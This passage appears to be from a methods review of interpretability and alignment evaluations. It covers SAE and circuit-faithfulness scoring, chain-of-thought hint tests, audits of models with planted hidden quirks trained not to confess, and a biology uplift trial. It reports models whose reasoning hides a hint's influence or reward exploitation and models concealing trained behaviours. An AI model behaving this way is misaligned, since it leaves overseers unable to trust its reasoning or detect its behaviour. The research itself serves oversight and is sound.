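These percentages describe individual latents. Scoring two SAEs by the same procedure on many latents can still reveal a real difference, even a small one, because most of the luck in sampling averages out over hundreds of latents. This is why Chanin found a standard deviation of only 0.004 for an average over 1,000. Scores are more likely to mislead when someone picks out the few best latents or compares papers that used different texts. Average simulation scores on Pythia ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 depending on the collection of texts. The architecture's share also depends on which SAEs are compared, and it would probably have been larger if van der Ben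 and colleagues had included a fully random SAE.

Heap and colleagues used fuzzing, which van der Ben and colleagues consider unreliable under every change they tried. Heap and colleagues averaged their scores over 100 latents, so this unreliability affects their results less than it would affect scores for single latents. Fuzzing also distinguished their noise control from everything else. The trained and random models also had similar scores under detection, which van der Ben and colleagues found to be the most stable method overall.

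### One direction that dominates the variance

A few dimensions of a language model's activations can take enormous values on certain tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that these massive activations distort two common ways of evaluating SAEs.

The first is the variance explained. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, a single direction held between 70 and 99.9 percent of the variance. SAEs rebuild that direction almost perfectly, so nearly all their errors lie elsewhere. If $w_1$ is the direction's share of the variance, then

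$$\frac{\text{share unexplained outside the direction}}{\text{share unexplained overall}}\approx\frac{1}{1-w_1}.$$

In Qwen 2.5 7B this ratio is about 890. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for that model explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but left 33 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

The second is importance, which researchers measure by removing one latent and seeing how much worse the language model predicts text. Many different sets of latents can add up to the dominant direction, and each training run produces a different set. The latents in a set also point partly in other directions, where their contributions cancel out. Removing one latent leaves the others' contributions uncancelled, which damages the model's predictions and makes the removed latent look important. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no counterpart in an SAE trained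 with another seed, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction from the activations, trained the SAE on the remainder, and added the direction back afterwards. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred in another run rose from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent.

The correction shows that the 99.96 percent figure made the SAEs look much better than they were, but also that the finding that their most important latents are arbitrary was largely an artefact. The broader finding that SAEs differ between seeds still holds, because only 44 to 68 percent of all latents recurred even after the correction. The effect also depends on the model. In Gemma 2 2B, which Korznikov and colleagues and Chanin used for their main tests, the dominant direction held 78 percent of the variance, which makes the ratio about 4.5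 instead of 890.

### Which verdicts depend on these scores

An unreliable score undermines both positive and negative verdicts. If a partly random SAE can reach an autointerpretability score of 0.88, then neither a trained SAE's 0.90 nor the small gap between the two scores is good evidence about whether the trained SAE has found a model's concepts. Noise can produce a winner among equally good SAEs or hide a real improvement. A score that falls as SAEs get better is worse than a noisy one, because repeating the measurement would only make people more confident in the wrong answer.

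Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs, so citing the paper as proof that SAEs are no better than random goes beyond what they claim. But the paper's findings are not only about metrics. On synthetic data, three kinds of SAE missed more than 90 percent of the features, and the choice of metric does not explain that failure.

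Some negative results hardly depend on these scores, such as Smith and colleagues' result on harmful requests, where detection was the goal. The probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues is also better supported than most, because a test built on its 113 datasets was the most reliable one in Chanin's audit. The scores matter most for claims about whether SAEs recover the concepts a model actually uses, and the best evidence on that question still comes from artificial data.

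## Whether circuit explanations survive a change of settings

A circuit explains one behaviour, so researchers can test it more directly than they can test an SAE's dictionary, by ablating the other parts of the model. But they have to decide how to ablate those parts and how to measure what remains. Since 2024 several papers have found that these decisions change both the scores circuits get and which circuits researchers find.

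### The indirect object task

Much of the evidence comes from a single task and one model, GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave the model unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary", the indirect object. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time.

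GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which move information from one token to another. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output and found a circuit of 26 heads. Some detect that "John" has occurred twice, others steer attention away from "John", and a third group copies the remaining name to the output.

To test the circuit, the researchers used mean ablation on the heads outside it, replacing each head's activation with its average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. These sentences are corrupted inputs, which keep the structure of the original but lack the information needed for the answer. Resample ablation instead uses the activation from a single corrupted input, and zero ablation sets the head's activation to zero.

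A faithfulness metric measures how much of the behaviour remains. Wang and colleagues used the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 for the full model and 0.46 less for the circuit, so the circuit recovered

$$\frac{3.10}{3.56}\approx 87\%.$$

The researchers also disabled the heads that copy the name, and the logit difference fell by only 5 percent because other heads took over. A model can therefore have several circuits that produce the same answer, and a search for a single circuit may find any of them.

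### One circuit with many faithfulness scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, listed six choices behind every ablation test:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate whole components or the connections between them, called edges
- what to replace the activations with
- which tokens to ablate
- whether to remove information from a normal input or restore it to a corrupted one
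- whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

In a rescoring of the 26-head circuit, ablating edges instead of whole heads raised the score substantially, and ablating at every token instead of only the relevant ones lowered it. Some combinations gave scores above 100 percent or below zero. The test closest to the original hypothesis, which ablated edges at specific tokens, had a median well above 100 percent. A score above 100 percent also means the circuit is unfaithful, because its output favors the right name more strongly than the full model's does.

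Even the order of averaging matters, as it did with the steering scores. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3.4 and 1. If we average the logit differences first, the circuit recovers $2.2/2.25\approx98$ percent. If we calculate the percentage for each prompt first, we get 85 and 200 percent, which average 142.5 percent. The first method hides the circuit's large error on the second prompt. Miller and colleagues found that the real circuit also matched the model much better on average than on individual prompts.

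Some of these choices change the question being asked. Zero ablation removes even the information that a name should come next, so a circuit must include the mechanism that determines this in order to pass. Mean ablation over other sentences about people leaves that information in place. But the question of how GPT-2 picks a name gives no reason to prefer one order of averaging over another.

In one case, the choice of ablation produced a negative result. An earlier paper tested three automatic circuit-finding methods on tiny transformers compiled from known programs, and none fully recovered the correct circuit. In one of these transformers, an edge carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Resample ablation leaves that information unchanged, so the edge seems unnecessary, while zero ablation destroys it. The earlier paper used zero ablation to decide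 which edges were correct, but the methods it tested relied on resampling. When Miller and colleagues used resampling for both, and made all three methods work on edges, each recovered the circuit perfectly. This result doesn't show how well the methods work on a trained language model, where nobody knows the correct circuit.

### Repeating the search

Automatic methods for finding circuits usually score each edge by how much ablating it changes the output, average the scores over many prompts, and keep the highest-scoring edges. Computing exact scores requires separate model runs for every edge, so researchers often estimate them from gradients. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) tested how stable these methods' results are.

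In GPT-2 small, an edge's exact score typically varied between prompts with a standard deviation of about half its mean. With the gradient estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. The researchers then repeated the search on 100 bootstrap samples, which are new datasets made by drawing prompts at random from the original one, with repeats allowed. They compared two circuits with edge sets $A$ and $B$ by the Jaccard index:

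$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|},$$

which is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no edge in common. Over three models and three tasks, it averaged 0.56.

It was about 0.8 with new prompts or paraphrases of the old ones. Bootstrap samples should vary about as much as new samples of the same size, so the two tests may have differed in some other way. If so, 0.56 may exaggerate the instability.

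Changing the method had larger effects. On the indirect object task, two circuits from a one-billion-parameter Llama model had an index of only 0.071. They had nine and six edges and shared one. But every circuit in this comparison gave a different output from the full model on at least 69 percent of prompts, so the result is weak evidence about whether more accurate circuits would also disagree. The result is more convincing for another task, completing a date range with a later year. Two circuits that differed from the model on only about 20 percent of those prompts had 10 and 28 edges and shared just three.

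Méloux and colleagues point out that better estimates or more data might remove some of this instability. It would be harder to remove if several circuits explained the behaviour equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), an earlier paper by the same three researchers and a fourth, found this in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Several different circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error, so no amount of data can distinguish between them on that criterion.

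### A multiverse of circuit discovery

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, August 2026) is the closest thing interpretability has to a multiverse analysis in social science. It starts from the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. A circuit would be poor documentation if a second competent analyst, using the same tools on the same model, would have given a different description.

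Mahale preregistered the plan and took every option from published code. The seven decisions were the objective used to score edges (seven options), the type of ablation (seven), the corruption (four), the faithfulness metric (four), the threshold that sets the circuit's size (three), the prompt format (two) and the random sample of prompts (five). Two types of ablation don't use corrupted inputs, which left 18,480 valid specifications. Every run with one of the objectives crashed because of a bug in the library that Miller and colleagues released, so Mahale ran the remaining 15,840 specifications on GPT-2 small, using the indirect object task.

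A fixed program, which Mahale calls the claim map, turned each circuit into a standard statement. In the main version, the statement gives the part of the model where most of the circuit lies (early, middle or late layers) and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed. Of the 15,840 specifications, 7,561 produced a claim. The flip rate, or the chance that two of these specifications produce different claims, was 73.2 percent. The most common claim, with a modal share of 41.1 percent, placed the behaviour in early layers with a distributed circuit. The second most common, with 28.5 percent, placed it in late layers with a sparse circuit. The median pair of circuits had a Jaccard index of only 0.04.

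The flip rate would have stayed high even if analysts had agreed on one decision. Fixing the metric reduced it to 59.4 percent, and fixing any other single decision left it above 70 percent. The choice of random prompt sample made almost no difference.

### How much of the flip rate comes from circuit size

Mahale discloses most of the weaknesses of this result, and some of them are serious. The first is that 52.3 percent of specifications produced no claim, because the rule for choosing a circuit's size found no acceptable circuit. This rate was 0.3 percent for comprehensiveness, which measures the damage from removing a circuit, and 78 percent for sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit works alone. Comprehensiveness therefore supplied 52 percent of the claims instead of the planned 25 percent.

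This also affects the figure of 59.4 percent, which gives equal weight to every pair of specifications with the same metric. By the published counts, about 77 percent of those pairs used comprehensiveness, so the figure is mostly a result about that one metric. An analyst whose settings gave no circuit would have had nothing to report. If we count that outcome as a tenth conclusion, it becomes the most common one, and the flip rate falls to about 67 percent.

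The claim map is also an analyst's choice. Mahale tried nine other ways of defining the size classes, and the flip rate stayed between 70 and 77 percent. When the claims didn't mention size, the rate was 57.3 percent. Mahale reports no checks that move the boundaries between early, middle and late layers. The map also ignores what the heads do, so it can't produce the three-step explanation that Wang and colleagues gave. Two analysts could agree on those steps and still make different claims about layers.

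Circuit size matters most. The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 of the model's 32,491 edges, and most of the disagreement was between small and large circuits. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate dropped to 27.5 percent, or 27.1 percent when the statement included only the layers. The two most common claims may both be true, although Mahale describes them as contradictory. The heads that copy the name are near the end of the model and depend on earlier ones. A circuit of 10 edges might include only that last step, while one of 10,000 edges covers almost a third of the model.

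But 27 percent is too reassuring. These are some of the results by size:

| Edges | Specifications | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

All the circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges led to the same claim, but so did random ones, because a random circuit that large touches every component. Agreement at those sizes is therefore uninformative. At the other sizes, circuits with the same number of edges led to different claims about 45 percent of the time.

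The comparison with random circuits also depends on circuit size. With all sizes pooled, the discovered circuits looked less consistent than random ones (73.2 against 67.7 percent, where higher means less consistent). At equal sizes, they were more consistent (27.5 against 42.3 percent). The table shows that the second result comes from the smaller circuits, where random selection can give different claims. The first comparison therefore does not prove that circuit discovery is worse than chance.

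Many of the circuits also barely work, a problem Mahale doesn't emphasise. Average accuracy rose from 51 percent for the smallest circuits to 95 percent for the largest. If accuracy here means preferring the right name of the two, the smallest circuits did about as well as chance. Circuits with 10 edges supplied a third of all the claims. Few researchers would publish a circuit that can't do the task, so a fairer multiverse would count claims only from circuits that reach a minimum accuracy.

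The conclusion that analysts can get different layer claims from the same model still holds. But the 73 percent figure does not measure how often competent analysts would disagree, even about this one model and task. Mahale had also registered a smaller replication on Pythia-160m, with 924 searches, but had not run it when the paper appeared. No results seem to have been published by early December 2026.

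### Different circuits with the same function

If a model has several routes to an answer, two circuits can share few edges and still describe the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this with a copying task. The model reads five words, then a target word, then ten other words, then the first five again, and has to produce the target. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and mixed the bands in a fifth condition. They searched for a circuit three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

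Circuits for different word-frequency bands differed. In the largest model, the average Jaccard index between bands was 0.366. But the average between repeated searches within a band was only 0.385, so most of the difference was not due to word frequency.

The researchers tested each circuit on the other frequency bands, and average accuracy fell by only two or three percentage points. In every model but the smallest, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of a circuit's performance. On a second task, choosing between "is" and "are", circuits again worked well on words of other frequencies.

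Transfer was less even than these averages suggest. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words had 92.1 percent accuracy on more common words, but circuits found with more common words had only 71.7 percent accuracy on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. That fits the results of the second task, where rare-word circuits were not systematically larger and the pattern mostly reversed.

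Another of their tests is harder to interpret. They started with the edges common to all five conditions (the common core), added the edges "specific" to one band, and found that the added edges helped on other bands 81 to 97 percent as much as on their own. The paper defines specific edges as those found in a single condition. Yet in every model, the improvement on the edges' own band equals the whole gap between the common core and the full circuit. Elsewhere, the paper attributes that gap almost entirely to edges shared by three or more conditions. The "specific" edges in this test may therefore have included many shared ones, which would make good transfer unsurprising.

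The remaining advantage on a circuit's own band was small but statistically significant. The researchers suspect resample ablation caused it, because the advantage disappeared under zero ablation and was not significant under mean ablation. But zero ablation left the three largest models almost unable to do the task. Under mean ablation, the estimated advantage in those models was two to four times as large, but the estimates were noisier. These checks can't rule out a small real difference.

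Good evidence that the tests can detect a large difference comes from small transformers trained to follow one of two rules depending on the first token, either copying from the prompt or answering from a memorised table. In six of these models, direct ablation showed that the rules relied on different components. Circuits for the two rules shared few edges, and the edges specific to one rule did not contribute to the other.

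To address the objection that different circuits might do the same thing, Mahale measured whether pairs of circuits were right on the same examples. They agreed on 60 percent of examples, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.015 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Low kappa is expected for the smallest circuits because their answers were close to random. But kappa also stayed below 0.05 among the large, accurate circuits, so they too made mostly different mistakes.

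The same correction weakens one of Bayat Makou and colleagues' arguments. In the four larger models, pairs of their circuits agreed on 78 to 93 percent of examples. Given the average accuracies in the paper, circuits with unrelated mistakes would agree on about 77 to 91 percent. The paper's case depends on its transfer results, which this correction doesn't affect.

The two papers are compatible because they test different changes. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words but kept one search method, ACDC, which removes edges one at a time if this hardly changes the output. Mahale varied the method, using a family of methods that score edges from gradients. On the copying task, circuits from one gradient method had accuracies of 2 to 15 percent in the four larger models, compared with 88 to 96 percent for ACDC circuits of the same size. Some of the instability found by Mahale and by Méloux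 and colleagues may therefore come from the gradient methods, and a multiverse built around ACDC might be more stable. It would also take more computing time, since the 75 copying circuits took about 736 GPU hours.

A description of a circuit's algorithm may also hold under changes that alter the circuit's list of edges. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) tracked circuits in Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' summary of its finding, the algorithm stayed stable even though individual components changed.

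### Two explanations of the same behaviour

Researchers sometimes disagree about the algorithm as well. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) studied small networks trained to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the rotations and reflections of a square. They proposed an algorithm and reported, with support from ablations, that networks consistently learn it, although the precise circuits varied arbitrarily between networks. Stander and colleagues published a competing explanation in 2024. According to *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), a third paper concluded in 2025 that both explanations were partly correct but had been impossible to compare directly because of differences in method.

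Lan and colleagues use the case to argue for shared auditing guidelines and a public platform for replications, criticism and negative results. One dispute can't establish how common such conflicts are, but this one shows that an explanation can pass its own ablation tests and peer review and still be incomplete. A multiverse analysis would have helped little here, because counting the specifications that favoured each explanation could not have revealed that both were partly right. Finding that out required a new analysis that could accommodate the evidence for each.

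## Alignment evaluations that report unfaithful reasoning or find nothing

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text looks like an explanation of the answer, and if it were accurate, people could monitor a model by reading it. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. The faithfulness of a circuit is a different idea. Tests of written reasoning, audits for hidden behaviour, and trials of what a model enables people to do all help people decide how far to trust a model. Negative results from these evaluations depend on how researchers build and grade them.

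### The hint experiment

The usual test of written reasoning plants an influence that the researchers know about. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. The hint may be that a professor favours B, or that the model itself chose B earlier. If the model switches to B, the hint presumably caused the switch, and the reasoning counts as faithful only if it acknowledges the hint. The score is

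$$\frac{\text{switches in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}.$$

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran this test with six kinds of hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, acknowledged the hint in only 39 percent of the cases where the model switched its answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25 percent, so someone reading either model's reasoning would have missed most of the hints' influence.

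A single percentage can hide large differences between types of hint. Young cites another study of DeepSeek-R1 on logic puzzles in which the model acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones.

### Three graders for the same reasoning

Analysts also have to decide what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied different graders to the same reasoning, taken from 10,276 cases in which one of 12 open-weight models had switched to a wrong answer after a hint.

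The simplest grader searched the reasoning for 38 word patterns, such as "the professor suggested", and gave a faithfulness rate of 74.4 percent. Another used the same patterns, then had a panel of three language models vote on any reasoning without a match, which gave 82.6 percent. For the last grader, Young asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, which gave 69.7 percent. The first rate is the least secure, because Young's breakdown of the word search by type of hint implies about 82 percent. The 95 percent intervals around the other two rates are less than two points wide, so sampling error cannot explain the 12.9-point gap between them.

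The gap was much larger for some hints than for others:

| Type of hint | Patterns and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (somebody suggests the answer) | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| Consistency (the model supposedly gave it before) | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| Unethically obtained information | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |
| Grader hacking | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |

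If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, Cohen's kappa is

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

For sycophancy hints, the two graders applied a similar test with very different strictness. The panel version accepted the reasoning in 1,978 of the 2,034 cases, and Sonnet accepted it in 1,097. In 883 cases only the panel version accepted the reasoning, and in only two did Sonnet alone accept it. The graders agreed on 56.5 percent of cases, compared with 53.7 percent expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.06. This low kappa doesn't show that their judgments were unrelated, because with totals that far apart they could have agreed on at most 1,153 cases, for a kappa of 0.064.

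For sycophancy hints, the verdict depends on the grader. The reasoning left out the hint in 3 percent of cases by one grader's standard and 46 percent by the other's. For consistency hints, the figures are 31 and 65 percent, so the claim that models often fail to acknowledge such hints holds under both standards, but the estimated rate differs. Across all five hint types, both graders rejected the reasoning in 1,069 cases, or about 10 percent.

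Changing the grader also changed which models looked most faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 with the panel version, at 98.9 percent, and seventh with Sonnet, at 68.3 percent. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The rank correlation between the two orderings was 0.67, but with 12 models the 95 percent interval is wide, from 0.16 to 0.90. The type of hint may explain some of the changes in rank, because each model's score covers only the hints that changed its answers. A model that changed its answers mostly after sycophancy hints would see its score fall most under the stricter grader.

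None of this reverses Anthropic's result. DeepSeek-R1 scored between 74.8 and 94.8 percent with Young's graders, far above Anthropic's 39 percent. But Anthropic, like Young, used a grader based on a Sonnet model, so the gap between 39 and 74.8 must come at least partly from other differences, such as the prompts and the version of DeepSeek-R1. Young writes that the three figures measure different constructs and do not contradict one another. This explains the gap between 74.8 and 94.8 well, because the graders judged the same reasoning, but nobody has shown that it explains Anthropic's lower figure.

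### Mentioning a hint and depending on it

Suppose a model writes that the professor suggested B, works through the chemistry, and also arrives at B. The word search counts the reasoning as faithful because it mentions the professor. Sonnet counts it as unfaithful because the text presents the chemistry as the reason and the professor as incidental.

Young considers both readings defensible. But these cases are in the dataset because the model gave a different answer without the hint, so its claim to have reached B independently is probably false, though not certainly, since almost any change to a prompt can alter an answer. Sonnet's standard is therefore better for judging whether the text explains the answer correctly. For a person watching for undue influence, a mention of the hint may be enough, since they then know what to check.

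The stricter standard also has problems. In one metadata case, a model wrote that answer D fitted the "expected format". The word search found no match, but Sonnet classified the phrase as an implicit reference to the hint. Young had no human labels to settle such cases. All three graders read only the text, so none could check whether the model's internal computation relied on the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the test more generally because treating every failure to mention a hint as unfaithful assumes that a model's internal computation can be written out cleanly as a series of steps. If it can't, any readable account has to leave something out, and an omission is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than a false statement.

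METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that reasoning can be informative even when a test scores it as unfaithful. Young credits a similar argument to Baker and colleagues, and explains that reasoning would ideally mirror a model's computation perfectly, but a monitor only needs it to correlate with safety-relevant behaviour. For example, a chain of thought might reveal a plan to delete someone's files without mentioning the professor.

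This is a good reply to anyone who concludes from a low score that reading the reasoning is useless. It works less well when the unmentioned influence is itself the misbehaviour. Young describes another Anthropic experiment in which models learned in training to exploit hints for reward, and their reasoning mentioned this less than 2 percent of the time.

Researchers must also choose which text to grade. Many reasoning models produce a long passage of thinking followed by a shorter answer for the user. In Young's keyword analysis, about 87.5 percent of the thinking passages acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6 percent of the answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgment, but a short answer would leave out much of the thinking anyway. Grading only the answers would give a far more negative result from the same runs.

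### Finding a behaviour that researchers planted

Auditors also don't know the truth in advance, so researchers test an auditing tool by training a known behaviour into a model, called a model organism, and checking whether the tool reveals it. If the tool fails, the cause may be the tool or the way the researchers made the model.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained three harmless quirks into two small models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. The quirks were false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions. The study used seven training methods. Four fine-tuned a finished model, either on conversations that showed the quirk or on documents that described it, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. Two more used direct preference optimisation (DPO),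 which trains a model to prefer one answer over another, again with and without unrelated data.

The seventh method was meant to be more realistic. The researchers repeated the DPO stage of the model's original training, but worked the quirk into less than 2.5 percent of the examples. An unintended behaviour might enter a model in much the same way.

A strong quirk is easier to find than a weak one, so the researchers adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried four tools:

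- an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words
- steering with the average difference between the activations of the altered and original models, after which a language model guesses the quirk from the steered text
- the logit lens, which converts activations in the middle of a model into the tokens they would favour if they were the final ones
- the Jacobian lens, which corrects the logit lens for changes in how successive layers represent information

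The prompts for the oracle and for the steered text were unrelated to the quirks. To estimate a noise floor, the researchers used the judge for one quirk to grade models that had a different quirk. For example, the submarine judge credited up to 6.4 percent of the oracle's results on the Italian-food models at one layer, although those models had no submarine quirk.

### How much the training method matters

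These are the results of the logit lens for the submarine quirk in OLMo, which has 16 layers numbered from 0. The score is the average probability that the lens gives to submarine-related tokens among its top 100:

| Training | How often the quirk appears | Score at layer 14 | Score at layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO within the original training | 80.5% | 0.012 | 0.034 |
| Later DPO, with unrelated data | 77.5% | 0.073 | 0.095 |
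| Later DPO, quirk data only | 74.9% | 0.101 | 0.208 |
| Conversations, with unrelated data | 76.6% | 0.008 | 0.162 |
| Conversations, quirk data only | 75.2% | 0.003 | 0.687 |

The researchers excluded the submarine models trained on documents because a language model could often guess the quirk from the OLMo versions' ordinary answers. All five models bring up submarines about equally often, yet at layer 15 the highest score is 20 times the lowest. The model that scores highest at layer 15 scores lowest at layer 14, though scores this small may be little more than noise. A study using only one training method and one layer could have reported that the logit lens finds the quirk easily or hardly at all, depending on which method and layer it used.

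The realistic DPO models were the hardest or second hardest to interpret with the oracle and with steering, for every quirk and both base models. Otherwise, the ranking of the training methods depended on the quirk, the tool and the base model. Generating new training data for the submarine quirk made that quirk harder to find. Earlier work had found that mixing in unrelated data reliably hides quirks. Here, it lowered the oracle's accuracy in two of eight comparisons on OLMo, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

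Random variation in training doesn't seem to explain these differences. When Szablewski and colleagues retrained the cake models with the data in two other orders, most scores changed little. But the tools did poorly on the cake quirk anyway, so their scores had little room to vary.

Distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's answers, greatly reduced the oracle's accuracy. The researchers trained clean models to imitate altered models built on the other base model, and again matched the strength of the quirk. The oracle's average accuracy was 41.1 percent on the original altered models, 16.3 percent on the imitators, and only 5.6 percent on imitators of DPO-trained models. One possible reason is that fine-tuning data often has an unnatural style that leaves traces in a model's activations, while an imitator is trained only on its teacher's ordinary answers.

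If so, artificial test models make tools look better than they are. Some evidence suggests that a badly made test model can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, reran the oracle and logit-lens audits on 19 models from the same suite. The logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). Of two cake models with equally strong quirks, one was so damaged that it repeated itself in ordinary conversation, and the lens revealed its quirk less often than the healthy model's. A correlation across 19 models can't show that damage caused the failures.

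Results on larger models also depend on how the models were trained. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B. They used either documents or conversations to plant the behaviour, then trained each model in one of two ways not to confess it. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. On document-trained models with the weaker kind of anti-confession training, tools that use a model's internals raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On conversation-trained models, the rate stayed at about 34 percent. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any kind of model.

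Sheshadri and colleagues did not match the strength of the behaviours across training methods, so strength may explain part of the difference. They also found that a tool could produce good evidence that the agent failed to use. A negative result from such an audit therefore depends on both the tool and the agent, and a better agent might reverse it.

### Why the SAE results went into an appendix

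Szablewski and colleagues also tested SAEs, but left them out of their main results because the scores were barely above noise. They could test only the Gemma models, which had ready-made SAEs, and they used a single SAE with 16,384 latents at layer 22 of 26. On 50 general prompts, they picked up to 150 latents whose activity increased most from the original model to the altered one. A language model then judged whether each latent's published description was related to the quirk, and the score was the share of latents judged related.

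Only one of 12 models beat its noise floor, with a score of 0.062 against a floor of 0.057. The floor estimates the level that 95 percent of irrelevant scores would fall below. If the tests were independent and SAEs revealed nothing at all, at least one of the 12 would still beat the floor

$$1-0.95^{12}\approx46\%$$

of the time, so the lone success means very little.

The 11 failures don't show that SAEs can't find quirks. Each floor came from only seven control scores, and some floors were higher than every control score. The published descriptions may also have been wrong, a problem that had already hurt SAEs' results on the AxBench steering benchmark. When the prompts concerned military subjects without mentioning submarines, all five submarine models scored above the floor, but an auditor could use such prompts only after working out which subject to investigate.

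The researchers reasonably left such an insensitive test out of the main comparison and reported it in full in an appendix. But they kept the logit lens in, even though many of its scores also fell below their noise floor. Someone who read only the main results would see four tools with mixed results and not learn that a fifth had found almost nothing.

### How much a clean audit should reassure anyone

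Suppose an auditor thinks there is a probability $p$ that a model has some hidden behaviour. The audit would find the behaviour with probability $s$ if it were there, and it never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the probability that the behaviour is there falls to

$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+1-p}.$$

Suppose $p=0.2$ and the activation oracle's chance of detection equals its average accuracy. At the 41.1 percent accuracy for the original altered models, a clean audit lowers the probability from 20 to about 13 percent. At the 5.6 percent accuracy for imitators of DPO-trained models, a clean audit lowers it only to 19 percent.

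The auditor doesn't know which figure applies to a model whose behaviour nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which also evaluates interpretability tools, says it is unclear whether gains measured on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones. The quirks that Szablewski and colleagues studied were also harmless, and their models were very small by current standards. Their results are therefore much better as evidence that detection rates vary than as estimates of the rate for any deployed model.

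### A trial with no significant effect

Null results in safety research also come from experiments on people. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks with or without AI models. Both groups could use the internet. The preregistered main outcome was completing a core set of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

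A test of whether AI increased success gave a P value of 0.759, which doesn't mean that AI made no difference. The risk ratio (the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it) was 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI either halving or doubling the success rate. Evidence of no effect would require an interval narrow enough to exclude every difference that matters, which is the idea behind equivalence tests.

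The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. They calculate that, at the rate they actually saw without AI, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

Other outcomes and statistical models were more favourable to AI:

| Analysis | Risk ratio | Uncertainty |
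|---|---|---|
| Core set, everyone | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 (P = 0.759) |
| Task with the clearest difference, everyone | 1.25 | P = 0.059 |
| Same task, people who completed the programme | 1.28 | P = 0.025 |
| Core tasks, Bayesian model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical new task, Bayesian model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

None of the individual tasks showed a significant difference when all participants were included. The one significant result in the table leaves out 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions. Random assignment makes the full groups comparable, but the people who stayed may differ between groups in ways that affect success. Hong and colleagues also tested several tasks, which raises the chance that at least one P value will be low by luck.

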